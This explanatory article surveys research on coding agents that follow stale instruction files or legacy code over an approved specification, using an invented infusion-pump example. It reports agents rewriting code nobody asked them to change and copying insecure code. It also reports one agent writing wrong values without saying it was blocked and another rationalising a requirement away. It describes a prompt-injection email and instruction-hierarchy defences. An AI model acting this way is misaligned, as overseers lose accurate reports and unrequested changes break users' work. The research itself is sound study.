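# Keeping coding agents anchored to the specification rather than legacy code

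## What counts as the specification, and how does code come to disagree with it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Developers often use such agents on existing programs, which usually come with some written account of what the program must do. Over the years the document and the code come to disagree, because someone changes one without updating the other. When an agent is then asked to add a feature, its new code will follow one or the other. The result of this conflict may be an odd date format in a web shop, or an injury if the software runs a medical pump or an aircraft.

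### How text reaches a coding agent

Codex CLI, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are two widely used coding agents. Each consists of a model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's context, runs its tools and returns their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written from inside OpenAI, describes how the model and harness interact. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, acting and verifying. The model's only information about a project is what it learned in training and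 what this growing prompt contains.

Some of the text in the prompt arrives as instructions, including the user's request and the instruction file, a project file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the harness gives the model at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to the format's website. Claude Code introduces the file's instructions with a preamble saying the model "MUST follow them exactly as written", as quoted in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that the model tries to comply but may fail, especially where instructions are vague or conflict.

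The rest arrives as tool output. When the agent opens a source file, searches the repository or runs the tests, the harness adds the result to the prompt as information. Xu and Wu explain that developers train models to rank this text below instructions so that a malicious sentence hidden in a web page or file cannot redirect the agent.

Most requirements documents reach the model as tool output too. Anthropic advises keeping a CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and the requirements for a medical device can run to hundreds of pages. A team can paste the relevant passage into the task prompt or have CLAUDE.md import another file at launch, though imported text takes up just as much of the model's context as text written in CLAUDE.md itself. Otherwise the agent has to find and open the document. If it does, the approved requirement has the same standing as the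 code that violates it. Researchers have begun to measure which source agents follow in such conflicts.

### Specifications, instruction files and tests

People who build software with agents use the word "spec" loosely. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, examined three tools that carry that label and found no general definition. She proposes defining a spec as a structured, behaviour-oriented text in natural language that guides a coding agent. Some teams write a spec for a single task and then drop it. Others keep it and edit it as the feature changes, and only these specs can come to disagree with the code.

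In the narrower sense that matters for safety, a specification is the approved written statement of what the software must do, divided into requirements that are usually numbered. Approval means that identifiable people have taken responsibility for the text, and safety standards for avionics and medical software rely on that.

An instruction file is distinct from the specification, though the agent reads it more directly. *Agent READMEs* (2025) sorted the contents of such files into 16 categories and found that testing, implementation details and architecture were the most common, while only 14.8% of files contained anything about security. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* tells users to treat CLAUDE.md as a living onboarding document, "not a spec". Claude Code's /init command drafts the file by analysing the project's existing code. Some of the model's instructions may therefore describe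 legacy code, meaning code that existed before the current task and may predate the current specification.

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, a device that pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. In revision B of the pump's software requirements specification, requirement SRS-112 calls for an alarm within 60 seconds of a blockage. Revision C, which the company has approved, shortens the limit to 30 seconds. Nobody has changed the program since, so its timer is still set to 60 seconds and its test still checks for 60. A developer now asks a coding agent to add a low-flow mode, for drugs given very slowly, that uses the same timer.

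Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, write a test as a pair (x, o), where x is an input or a sequence of actions and o is the test oracle, the part of the test that defines the correct result. In the invented pump test, x is "block the tube and let 60 seconds pass" and o is "alarm off at 59 seconds, on at 60". That oracle comes from revision B. The test passes today, but it will fail once someone corrects the timer to 30 seconds, because the alarm will already be on at 59.

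Engineers check whether tests can detect mistakes by deliberately putting small errors, called seeded faults or mutants, into a program. For example, changing the pump's 60 to 90 makes the test fail, so the test has detected the fault. But seeded faults are departures from the current program, so a set of tests can catch every one of them and still share a wrong number with the program. Sion and April make the general point that code and tests that come from one misreading of a specification can agree with each other and both be wrong.

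### Program, specification and need

Agreement between code and tests does not establish correctness, so something else has to. Many researchers use the account in Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Its main lesson, as Zave summarizes it, is that requirements are only about the environment. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the world outside the machine. He treats a specification as a restricted kind of requirement, one that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about that world.

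This usage clashes with everyday engineering, where each numbered line of a specification, such as SRS-112, is a requirement. The everyday sense is the more convenient one for talking about documents, so "need" can stand for what Zave and Jackson call the requirement. With P for the program, S for the specification, W for assumptions about the environment and R for the need, correct development has to meet two conditions:

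P ⊨ S

S ∧ W ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails" (whenever the left side is true, so is the right), and ∧ means "and". So the program must satisfy the specification, and the specification and the assumptions about the environment must together entail what people need. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, explain the second condition with a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never show green at the same time, and the need is that crossing cars do not collide. The need follows from the specification only if we assume that drivers obey the lights and their cars work. For the pump, R might be that no patient goes without a drug long enough to come to harm, and W must include the assumption that a nurse hears the alarm and comes.

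Together, the conditions imply P ∧ W ⊨ R, which means the program meets the need in the assumed environment. P ⊨ S is not necessary for this, because a program can violate its specification and still serve people well if the specification is stricter than it has to be or describes a world that has changed.

A program can also satisfy its specification exactly and still fail to do what people need. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car whose handbrake should release when the driver wants to set off. The specification requires the software to release it when the motor speeds up. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so software that meets the specification would release the brake on a parked car. Van Lamsweerde adds that assumptions about the world tend to change as the world does, so a specification can go out of date even if nobody edits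 it or the program.

Testing a program against its specification gives evidence only about whether the program satisfies that specification (P ⊨ S). Sion and April argue that verification alone cannot close the gap between S and R, and they leave people to judge whether S matches R.

### Three kinds of disagreement

In the simplest case, the specification is current and the code is wrong. P ⊨ S fails because a programmer misread a requirement or because the requirement changed after the code was written. The invented pump is an example. Somebody should correct the code and the tests whose oracles came from the older text, and look for other places that rely on the old value.

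In other cases the code is right and the specification is out of date. Developers fix a problem in a hurry, the fix works, and nobody updates the specification. Changing the code to match it would bring the problem back, so the code should stay as it is and the people who approve the specification should revise it. Task descriptions can be wrong even when experts prepared them for testing agents. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that SWE-bench Pro, a set of 642 programming tasks, needed a second version to correct task descriptions that conflicted with their own tests.

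Estimates of how often documents go stale vary, and the best recent ones cover instruction files, which may age differently from approved specifications. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first commit. They also cite a check of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files that referred to code no longer there. *Agent READMEs* found more frequent updates, with 59% to 67% of files modified in more than one commit. But files that are edited can still be out of date. According to research reviewed in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), the files keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions. This happens in busy projects too. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file written for agents still described it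 as a React 18 project for 13 days.

The wording of a statement doesn't reliably show whether the statement or the code is wrong. Xu and Wu give the line "Use print() for progress messages", which looks like a command but merely recorded how the code looked when somebody wrote it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises Zave and Jackson's distinction between statements in the indicative mood, which describe the world as it is without the machine, and statements in the optative mood, which describe it as people would like the machine to make it. The same distinction applies to statements about code. A description that conflicts with the code is false and should be changed, but a demand that conflicts with the code may still be sound, in which case the code should change. SRS-112 is a demand, while the line about print() is a description worded as a demand.

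The specification may also leave a choice open, which developers then settle in the code. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, describe a web service that has to return a task together with its identifier. The required behaviour doesn't determine whether the identifier is the number 1 or the text "1", and the tests accept both. Either choice satisfies the specification, but problems arise when a new request requires the other one, or when someone mistakes a habit for a rule. Zhu and colleagues observe that existing code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why. A chain of if-statements where a lookup table would do may reflect an old requirement or one programmer's taste. If anything depends on the choice, it belongs in the specification. Otherwise, following the existing code at least keeps the program consistent.

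### Telling them apart

An agent working on the pump can find 30 seconds in the document and 60 in both the timer and the test. In the example, the company approved a change and nobody implemented it. But the numbers would be the same if trials at 30 seconds had produced so many false alarms that the company went back to 60 and forgot to reissue the document. The commit dates would not show which happened, because the code is older than revision C in both cases, and the passing test would not show it either. Counting sources would mislead the agent, because the timer and the test both go back to revision B and so amount to only one piece of evidence for 60.

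SRS-112 also doesn't address the low-flow mode, because it was written before the mode existed. When a drug flows slowly, pressure behind a blockage may build up slowly too, so a limit that suits ordinary flow may not suit this mode. The developer's request specifies which timer to use, but not whether 30 seconds is achievable or safe at low flow. If an agent simply calls the existing timer, the new mode will get a 60-second limit, every existing test will pass, and the pump will have the same defect in two modes.

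The change request behind revision C, the results of any trials, or the engineer who signed the revision would settle the matter, but much of that evidence may lie outside the repository, where the agent cannot read it. The people responsible therefore have to decide which document or artifact is the authoritative source, the one that prevails when sources disagree. For the pump, it is revision C. An agent that has only the files has to guess at that decision unless somebody has written it down where the agent will read it.

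## Which source do coding agents follow when the two disagree?

Three research teams published controlled experiments on this question between August and October 2026. When agents had only the existing code to follow, they usually copied it. When a written rule contradicted the code, they nearly always followed the rule, even if it was out of date. Almost all the conflicts in these experiments concerned coding conventions, such as the format of an identifier, so applying the results to a requirement like SRS-112 involves some guesswork.

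### When agents have only the code to go by

Zhu and colleagues studied how agents respond to precedent, meaning an implementation choice already in the repository that an agent may copy. They built a small Python web service with three files for tasks (create, update and list) and three matching files for projects, then had the agent add a function that looks up a single task. They picked six details of the function that could each be written in two ways, including the number-or-text identifier mentioned earlier, and tested them one at a time. Hidden tests accepted both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, while gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol ran in Codex CLI. The researchers ran every condition 15 times, for a total of 5,625 runs.

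The researchers first deleted all six files to see what agents do without examples. For every detail, all four agents preferred the same version, which they chose in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers restored all six files, written in the version the agents had not preferred, the agents copied the files, again in 359 of 360 runs. The required behaviour was the same in both cases, but the task description for the runs with files also told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. Many projects give contributors the same advice, but the agents may have copied the files partly because they were told to.

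Real repositories are rarely so uniform, so the team also mixed the two versions. The table shows the share of runs in which agents used one version of a detail, by the number of files in one group that already used it. All the other files used the opposite version.

| Files using the version | Task files | Project files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
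| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

Sonnet followed the task files, but not simply because it overlooked the project files. In all 45 Sonnet runs where project files used text identifiers and task files used numbers, the project files appeared in the agent's context, and Sonnet explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs. The task files are closer to the new function both in the repository and in purpose, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two properties.

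Which file held an example could matter more than how many examples there were. gpt-6-sol used text identifiers in all 15 runs when the update and list files used them, but in none of 15 when the create and update files did. Sonnet copied a naming format in 11 of 15 runs when only the list file used it, but never when the create and update files both did. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus. Zhu and colleagues cannot explain why the list file had so much influence on the other two models.

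This suggests that partly correcting the infusion pump's code would do little good. If the company had changed the limit to 30 seconds in one module but not in the one the agent extends, the agent would probably copy the 60-second limit from the surrounding code.

The team repeated part of the study in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 solutions that passed the tests and that the researchers could classify followed the neighbouring code. For whether to wrap the response data in an extra layer, 355 of 417 did. In the Go project, Sonnet added the wrapper in none of its 30 runs, although the researchers had rewritten every neighbouring function to use one. So agents don't always copy nearby code, even when all of it follows the same convention.

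### When a written rule contradicts the code

Zhu and colleagues next gave agents guidance that contradicted all six files. They tested two of the details, identifiers and the wrapper, with two agents, Sonnet and gpt-6-sol. A run counted as a success if the code passed the hidden tests and used the version that the guidance called for. Out of 60 runs in each condition, agents succeeded in none with no guidance, 38 with a code example alone, 59 with a written rule, and all 60 with both.

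The code example did not work consistently. On identifiers, gpt-6-sol copied it in all 15 runs and Sonnet in none. Zhu and colleagues' interpretation is that an agent treats an example as one more precedent to weigh against those in the repository, whereas a rule determines which pattern to follow. A team that wants to move away from an old pattern should therefore describe the new one in words as well as show an example.

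The rule worked 60 out of 60 times in the task prompt and 60 out of 60 times in the instruction file. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

In all of these runs, the written rule was what the developers now wanted. Xu and Wu tested the opposite case, in which the rule is outdated. They wrote 40 small, working Python projects of three to eight modules that passed their tests. Each project came with a feature request and an instruction file that prescribed different conventions from those the code consistently used. Each feature required four or five choices between conventions, drawn from 16 kinds that included how to print messages, store money and signal errors. For each kind, the file's convention and the code's were swapped in some projects, so a model's tendency to use one convention could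 not favour either source.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol received only the feature request. Xu and Wu ran each agent twice on every project, and twice more with a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs. Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Both agents usually followed the outdated file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time.

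Claude Code told the user about the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, while Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80. Even so, 86.2% of Claude Code's choices in those 79 runs followed the file. In one reply it listed modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file. In these runs it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, none of which the user had asked it to change. Xu and Wu then restored the original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a data type called Column with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import it.

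These failures count against the agent because the code was right. In the pump example the code is wrong, so a correct change to the timer would also make a test fail. Whether the same habit causes damage or repairs it depends on which source is current.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) preceded both October studies, and Xu and Wu cite it as the first to show agents following a written rule over code that contradicts it. The team added STYLE.md, a file of ten engineering rules, to a repository whose modules broke either four or all ten of them. For example, one rule required the program to store money as whole cents, but the modules used floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In 39 runs, with three models in one harness and another agent in a second, the agents followed the document on every decision where it conflicted with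 the code.

The agents may have stored money as whole cents because it is good practice, rather than because the document specified it. To test this, the researchers swapped the sources, so that the code used whole cents and the document specified a format that causes rounding errors. The agents still followed the document, introducing rounding errors into a program that had avoided them.

Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how a bad document affects agents' decisions. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions and scored 3,385 decisions. Agents wrote the better form every time when they had a correct standard, never when they had an outdated one, and in 33% of decisions when they had no standard and only the code demonstrated the better form. They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place.

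The 33% figure does not fit well with the near-total copying in Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiment. The difference may come from the prompt, since they told agents to follow existing conventions, or from how closely the examples resembled the new code. Either way, the evidence that written rules influence agents is stronger than the evidence that existing code does. Without a written rule, an agent may copy nearby code or fall back on its own habits.

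### What makes the written rule prevail

A precedence rule is a written statement of which source prevails when two disagree. The rule in Zhu and colleagues' experiment named the format to use and explicitly gave it precedence over the existing code. Their results do not establish which part was necessary.

Xu and Wu's results suggest that naming a convention in the instruction file is usually enough for an agent to follow it. Claude Code's preamble tells the model to follow the file exactly. Codex CLI adds no such text, yet it followed the outdated file in 93.9% of its choices.

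Their additional sentence instead set which source takes priority, without naming any convention. It instructed the agent to follow the conventions in the code whenever documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% overall. Claude Code's share reached 94.4%, up from 7.5%, and Codex CLI's reached 88.3%, up from 0.8%.

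With the general sentence in place, both agents also reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, and neither rewrote existing code. Codex CLI's test pass rate rose from 78.8% to 100%. A single sentence can therefore redirect an agent across many conventions, even if nobody knows in advance which lines of the file are out of date.

The same sentence would be harmful in the pump project. A requirements specification is documentation, so an agent that followed the sentence would keep the 60-second limit and mention revision C in its final reply. The pump company needs a general sentence that gives the approved specification precedence over the code. None of the three teams tested one. Zhu and colleagues came closest with their rules for single conventions. Those rules worked, so a general version would probably work too, at least when the agent has the specification in its context.

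These experiments also show that obedience differs from source adherence, the degree to which an agent's work follows the authoritative source when sources conflict. Agents followed a current rule in one study and an outdated rule in the other at similar rates. In the second study, nobody had told the agents which source was authoritative, and following the file was a reasonable reading of their instructions. A high rate of rule-following therefore helps a team only if it keeps its rules correct.

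### Written rules in everyday projects

The controlled experiments used small projects and a few rules. Agents seem to be much less reliable in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 GitHub repositories.

The researchers used one language model to extract instructions from the files. They kept the 6,552 that were explicit, required a concrete action and would leave a visible result in the repository. "Run the linter" did not qualify because the resulting files don't show whether the agent ran it. A second model then wrote scripts to check each instruction. It produced 4,123 acceptable scripts, and 2,053 applied to at least one commit.

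On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed most instructions either always or never, with 54.4% followed in every applicable commit and 37.3% in none. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and so could score only 0% or 100%, which exaggerates the split. Even among instructions with at least five applicable commits, though, 86.2% were always or never followed. Copilot's average was 66.0%, Claude Code's 52.2% and Codex's 51.2%, but only the gap between Copilot and Claude Code held up when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with little evidence.

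The automatic checks are a serious weakness. When one of the researchers reviewed 94 of the accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common mistake was treating an example from the instruction file as a literal requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they were. The checks can also make agents look too compliant, because most of the scripts report compliance when a commit contains nothing relevant, and the team's filter for such commits may have missed some. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out, so 59.8% is a rough figure.

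The scripts examine whole files before and after a commit rather than just the lines the agent changed, so an agent that makes a small edit to an old file could be blamed for violations that were already there. The scripts also don't record how often the surrounding code contradicted an instruction, so the study cannot show whether agents ignored these rules because they were copying that code.

The number of rules may explain part of the gap between the laboratory and practice. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on realistic coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, spread over the system prompt, project files, tool descriptions and the user's messages. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules that applied. Every model did worse on rules that went against what models do by default, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Another language model judged most of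 the results, and a replacement judge agreed with it on only 62.1% of a sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The lower score on rules that went against default behavior is more reliable, because it also appeared in the results that simple programs could check.

Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, with nine older models, on conflicts between two written rules in different places. The models followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's request about equally often, and more often than rules in the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs). If that holds for current models, a developer cannot count on a line in the request to override an outdated line in CLAUDE.md. It would help to state which one takes precedence.

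### Conflicts that bear on safety

An agent might also copy a dangerous flaw from existing code, which is more worrying than a web service returning an identifier as text. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this in five widely used C and C++ projects. In these languages, a missing check on the size of an input can let an attacker crash or take over a program.

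The researchers chose 20 places where such a flaw had once existed, removed the code and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check. The researchers then built the program and tested it with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

All five agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need to consult the flawed code. In a second experiment, agents built new web applications in a repository that already held unrelated ones. Compared with having no existing applications in the repository, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct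 and secure by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

The prompt also made a difference. An instruction to follow the existing code style doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code for one model, GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9 points. In the C and C++ projects, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder about security each narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surroundings, but neither closed it for any agent. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed solutions, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

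This is the closest published test to the pump example, but it does not test a conflict between a specification and code, because the description in the C and C++ tasks did not require the missing check. The agents had only the code and their own knowledge of secure programming to go by. That knowledge evidently gave limited protection against a bad precedent.

The warnings were also far vaguer than the rules that worked for Zhu and colleagues. An agent told to "be careful" must work out what is wrong with the existing code, while a requirement such as SRS-112 states the correct value. A specific requirement would probably work better than a warning, but the two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of these experiments gave an agent an approved safety requirement along with code that violates it. The closest case is the money rule in Mohammadi and colleagues'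 study, since breaking it can produce wrong amounts. In that case, the agents followed the document whether it was right or wrong.

### Requirements that the agent has to look up

Zhu and colleagues, and Xu and Wu, used instructions that the harness loads automatically. Zhu and colleagues note that their results don't show whether an agent would discover a rule by itself. Agents usually have to find and open a requirements document themselves, so discovery matters a great deal for software like the pump's.

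The clearest example of a missed document comes from *Jinja*, an open-source Python library whose contribution guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an agent running the model Qwen 3.5 Flash extended one of the library's functions, added tests and updated the function's documentation, but did not update the changelog. The task description had not mentioned the changelog requirement. The agent's work passed all 171 functional checks because no functional test could have detected the omission.

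The benchmark *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) includes four tasks that test whether agents follow a specification as it changes. The requirements change over several rounds in a project document, and the request for a given round may say only that the specification has changed. An automatic check then compares the program with the current document. *EvoCode-Bench* predicts that agents that rely on the latest message will fail. This is the right kind of test for the pump, but four tasks are too few to support general conclusions.

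The evidence is better on what agents do once they have read a document. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, agents followed STYLE.md over the code in every trial, even though it was an ordinary file in the repository. However, the paper's appendix mentions tasks that told agents to reread the standard, so an instruction may partly explain why they followed it. The researchers leave open whether agents followed the document because it seemed authoritative, because it was in prose, or because of when they read it.

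Forgetting the rules does not seem to be the main danger. In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent a single document that stated 16 rules once, followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks. In all seven runs, the agent obeyed every rule to the end without reopening the document, even after the session reached about 140,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Agents are less predictable when they cannot find what they need. When the same team deleted the files containing values that a task required, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight runs. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported being blocked and wrote code with wrong values instead. Even Opus might not stop in the pump example, because nothing appears to be missing. The timer already contains a number, the test confirms it, and an agent that never opens revision C has no reason to ask.

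## Why do agents depart from a requirement they have read?

An agent might open revision C, read SRS-112 and still give the pump's new mode a 60-second limit. There are three plausible explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. The model may give too little weight to text from an opened file, imitate the surrounding code, or find a reason to accept something weaker than the requirement.

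### Training that ranks instructions

One explanation starts from a security problem called prompt injection. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that treats all instructions in its prompt alike may follow that order. As a defence, the OpenAI team trained a model to rank instructions by source. The application developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and, last, the output of tools.

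Under this hierarchy, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should comply. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. A misaligned instruction opposes the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with them. The model should ignore it, or refuse the request if it cannot proceed otherwise.

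The team taught the model the difference with artificial examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For simplicity, they treated every instruction that appears during browsing or tool use as misaligned. They trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the first, and then trained the first to answer as though the planted text were absent. The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

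Ignoring instructions that appear during tool use is a simplification that suits web pages better than requirements. A requirement such as "the alarm shall sound within 30 seconds" is also an instruction that appears during tool use, but the agent should follow it.

OpenAI has since allowed for such cases. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, sets out a longer ranking called the chain of command. It runs from root rules, which nobody can override, through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. However, a higher-ranked instruction can give them authority, even implicitly. When a user asks for a new feature, OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow instructions in AGENTS and README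 files and relevant code comments.

OpenAI clarified this point in October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the chain of command in either. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 text that its production models do not yet fully behave as the text describes.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command as a way to settle conflicts between instructions from sources such as OpenAI, developers and users. The pump's conflict is between two files that belong to the same company. An agent would open the requirements document and the timer's source code with the same tool, so both would arrive as tool output, and the chain of command would rank neither above the other. A comment beside the timer reading "alarm after 60 seconds" might even have more authority than the requirement, since OpenAI's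 example includes relevant code comments but not requirements documents.

This consequence is an inference from how harnesses deliver files, and the experiments test it only indirectly. Xu and Wu argue that their agents followed outdated instruction files because of the ranking, since the files arrived as instructions and the code as tool output. From this they predicted that agents would follow a file even after noticing that the code contradicts it, and that an instruction giving the code precedence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held. But they never delivered the same rule both as an instruction and as tool output, so the agents may have followed the files because they were worded as rules.

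Two other results suggest that rank only partly explains which instructions agents follow. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, the style guide prevailed over the code despite being an ordinary file, although some tasks told agents to reread it, which may count as delegating authority to it. In Huang and colleagues' small conflict test, rules in the system prompt tied exactly with rules in the user's request, even though the system prompt ranks higher. Rules in tool descriptions came lower, as the hierarchy would suggest, but the test did not cover tool output.

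Researchers are still refining the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level ranking in which violations near the top count as more severe. Extra levels would help the pump company only if one of them separated approved documents from the other files in a repository.

### Imitation of nearby code

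Language models learn by predicting how text continues, and in a source file the next function usually resembles the ones before it. So models very likely tend to copy nearby code.

Agents clearly copy existing code, but the near-total copying that Zhu and colleagues found is weak evidence of a fault, because both versions of each detail worked equally well and the prompt had asked the agents to follow existing conventions. Sun and colleagues' study of security flaws is a better test, since the code that agents imitated was dangerous. The agents usually identified the flaw when asked to review their own solutions, so ignorance of secure programming does not fully explain why they wrote it.

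It is less clear that imitation can override a requirement the agent has read. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents almost always followed a written rule, even when it conflicted with code they otherwise copied. Agents seem to imitate nearby code mainly when no written statement tells them what to do.

Whether a statement answers the question can itself be open to interpretation, though. SRS-112 sets a limit for blockages and doesn't mention the low-flow mode. An agent can follow that limit if it thinks the requirement covers all modes. If it thinks the requirement covers only the modes that existed when it was written, it has to find a limit elsewhere and might use the 60 seconds from the timer in the next file.

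Zhu and colleagues recommend recording implementation decisions together with the reasons and priorities behind them. If a comment beside the timer read "60 seconds, from SRS-112 revision B", an agent could trace the number to its source and check whether it still applied.

Models also have habits from training, which can work against a requirement even in an empty repository, so cleaning up old code would not remove them. To identify these habits, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models with a rule left out and looked at what the models did anyway. Models complied less with rules that opposed their habits. The gap was largest among the results that simple programs could check, where it averaged 13.1 percentage points, although those results contained a different mix of rules from the full set.

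### Specification satisficing

Sometimes an agent thinks of a correct solution and then chooses an incorrect one. Wang and Zhang call this "specification satisficing", after the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

Their definition concerns a requirement r in a task description D. An implementation choice meets r under a set of premises if the resulting behaviour satisfies r whenever those premises hold. The premises may come from D, or they may be conclusions that the agent reached while working. Specification satisficing occurs when three conditions hold:

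1. The agent considers a choice, a⁺, that meets r under D.
2. The agent commits to another choice it has considered, a°, that does not meet r under D.
3. The agent accepts a°, because a° meets r under the premises the agent holds at that moment.

The first condition excludes cases where the agent overlooked the requirement or never thought of a correct solution. Together, the second and third imply that the agent holds at least one premise that does not follow from the task description. Wang and Zhang call such premises "the reason". They base this definition on Zave and Jackson's argument that a specification meets a need only under certain assumptions about the world. In these cases, the agent has added its own assumptions.

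Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. The pump examples in the table are invented.

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | How it might appear in the pump task |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | Another reading is possible, and the code meets that one | The 30 seconds start when the pump confirms a blockage, not when the blockage occurs |
| Narrowed scope | Some situations the requirement covers will not arise | Nobody will use low-flow mode for a drug where a delay matters |
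| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | An alarm within 60 seconds is still reasonably quick |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement justifies weakening this one | A shorter limit would break the requirement to avoid false alarms |

Their main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The agent, running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. If some input fields fail to convert, the new feature should return a partial result that records both the converted fields and the failed ones. The task also required a method called refine, which accepts new data and uses it to fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted.

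Suppose field `a` has converted while `b` and `c` have failed, and the user supplies new values for `a` and `b`. The agent first considered applying new data only to the failed fields. That would fix `b` and leave `a` alone, as the task required. But the agent noticed that `c`, which had no new value, would lose its original error message. It aimed to keep that message, although the task didn't require it.

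It therefore switched to merging the whole original input with the new data, which let the new value of `a` overwrite the old one. The agent noticed the problem and called it "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It then decided that "preserving" could just mean that the fields remain in the result. The finished code failed two of 69 tests, so the benchmark counted the task as failed.

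Neither the rank of the instruction nor imitation of existing code explains this case well. The requirement was in the task description, not in low-ranked tool output, and the agent said it wanted to keep an error message, not match existing code. An agent may therefore fail to follow a requirement even when it is prominent in the prompt.

### Asking for departures before the code exists

Wang and Zhang argue that having an agent check its work against the task tends to fail because the agent still holds the premises behind its original choice, and so may accept that choice again. Their alternative, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes any code and works in two steps.

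In the first step, the agent receives a message that appears to come from the task's maintainers, who may revise the description. The message asks the agent, as their adviser, to list each requirement it has decided it need not follow exactly, what it chose to do instead, and why. The agent does not have to judge whether the choice is a mistake. As an adviser on the wording, it has a reason to report even the choices it is satisfied with as a developer.

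In the second step, SATISFIX tells the agent that the maintainers did not send the message and that the task has not changed. The agent returns to the role of developer. It lists alternatives to each reported choice and plans how to check the choice against the task and the repository, but does not decide yet. A final message tells it to carry out the plan, decide whether to keep or change each choice, and finish the task.

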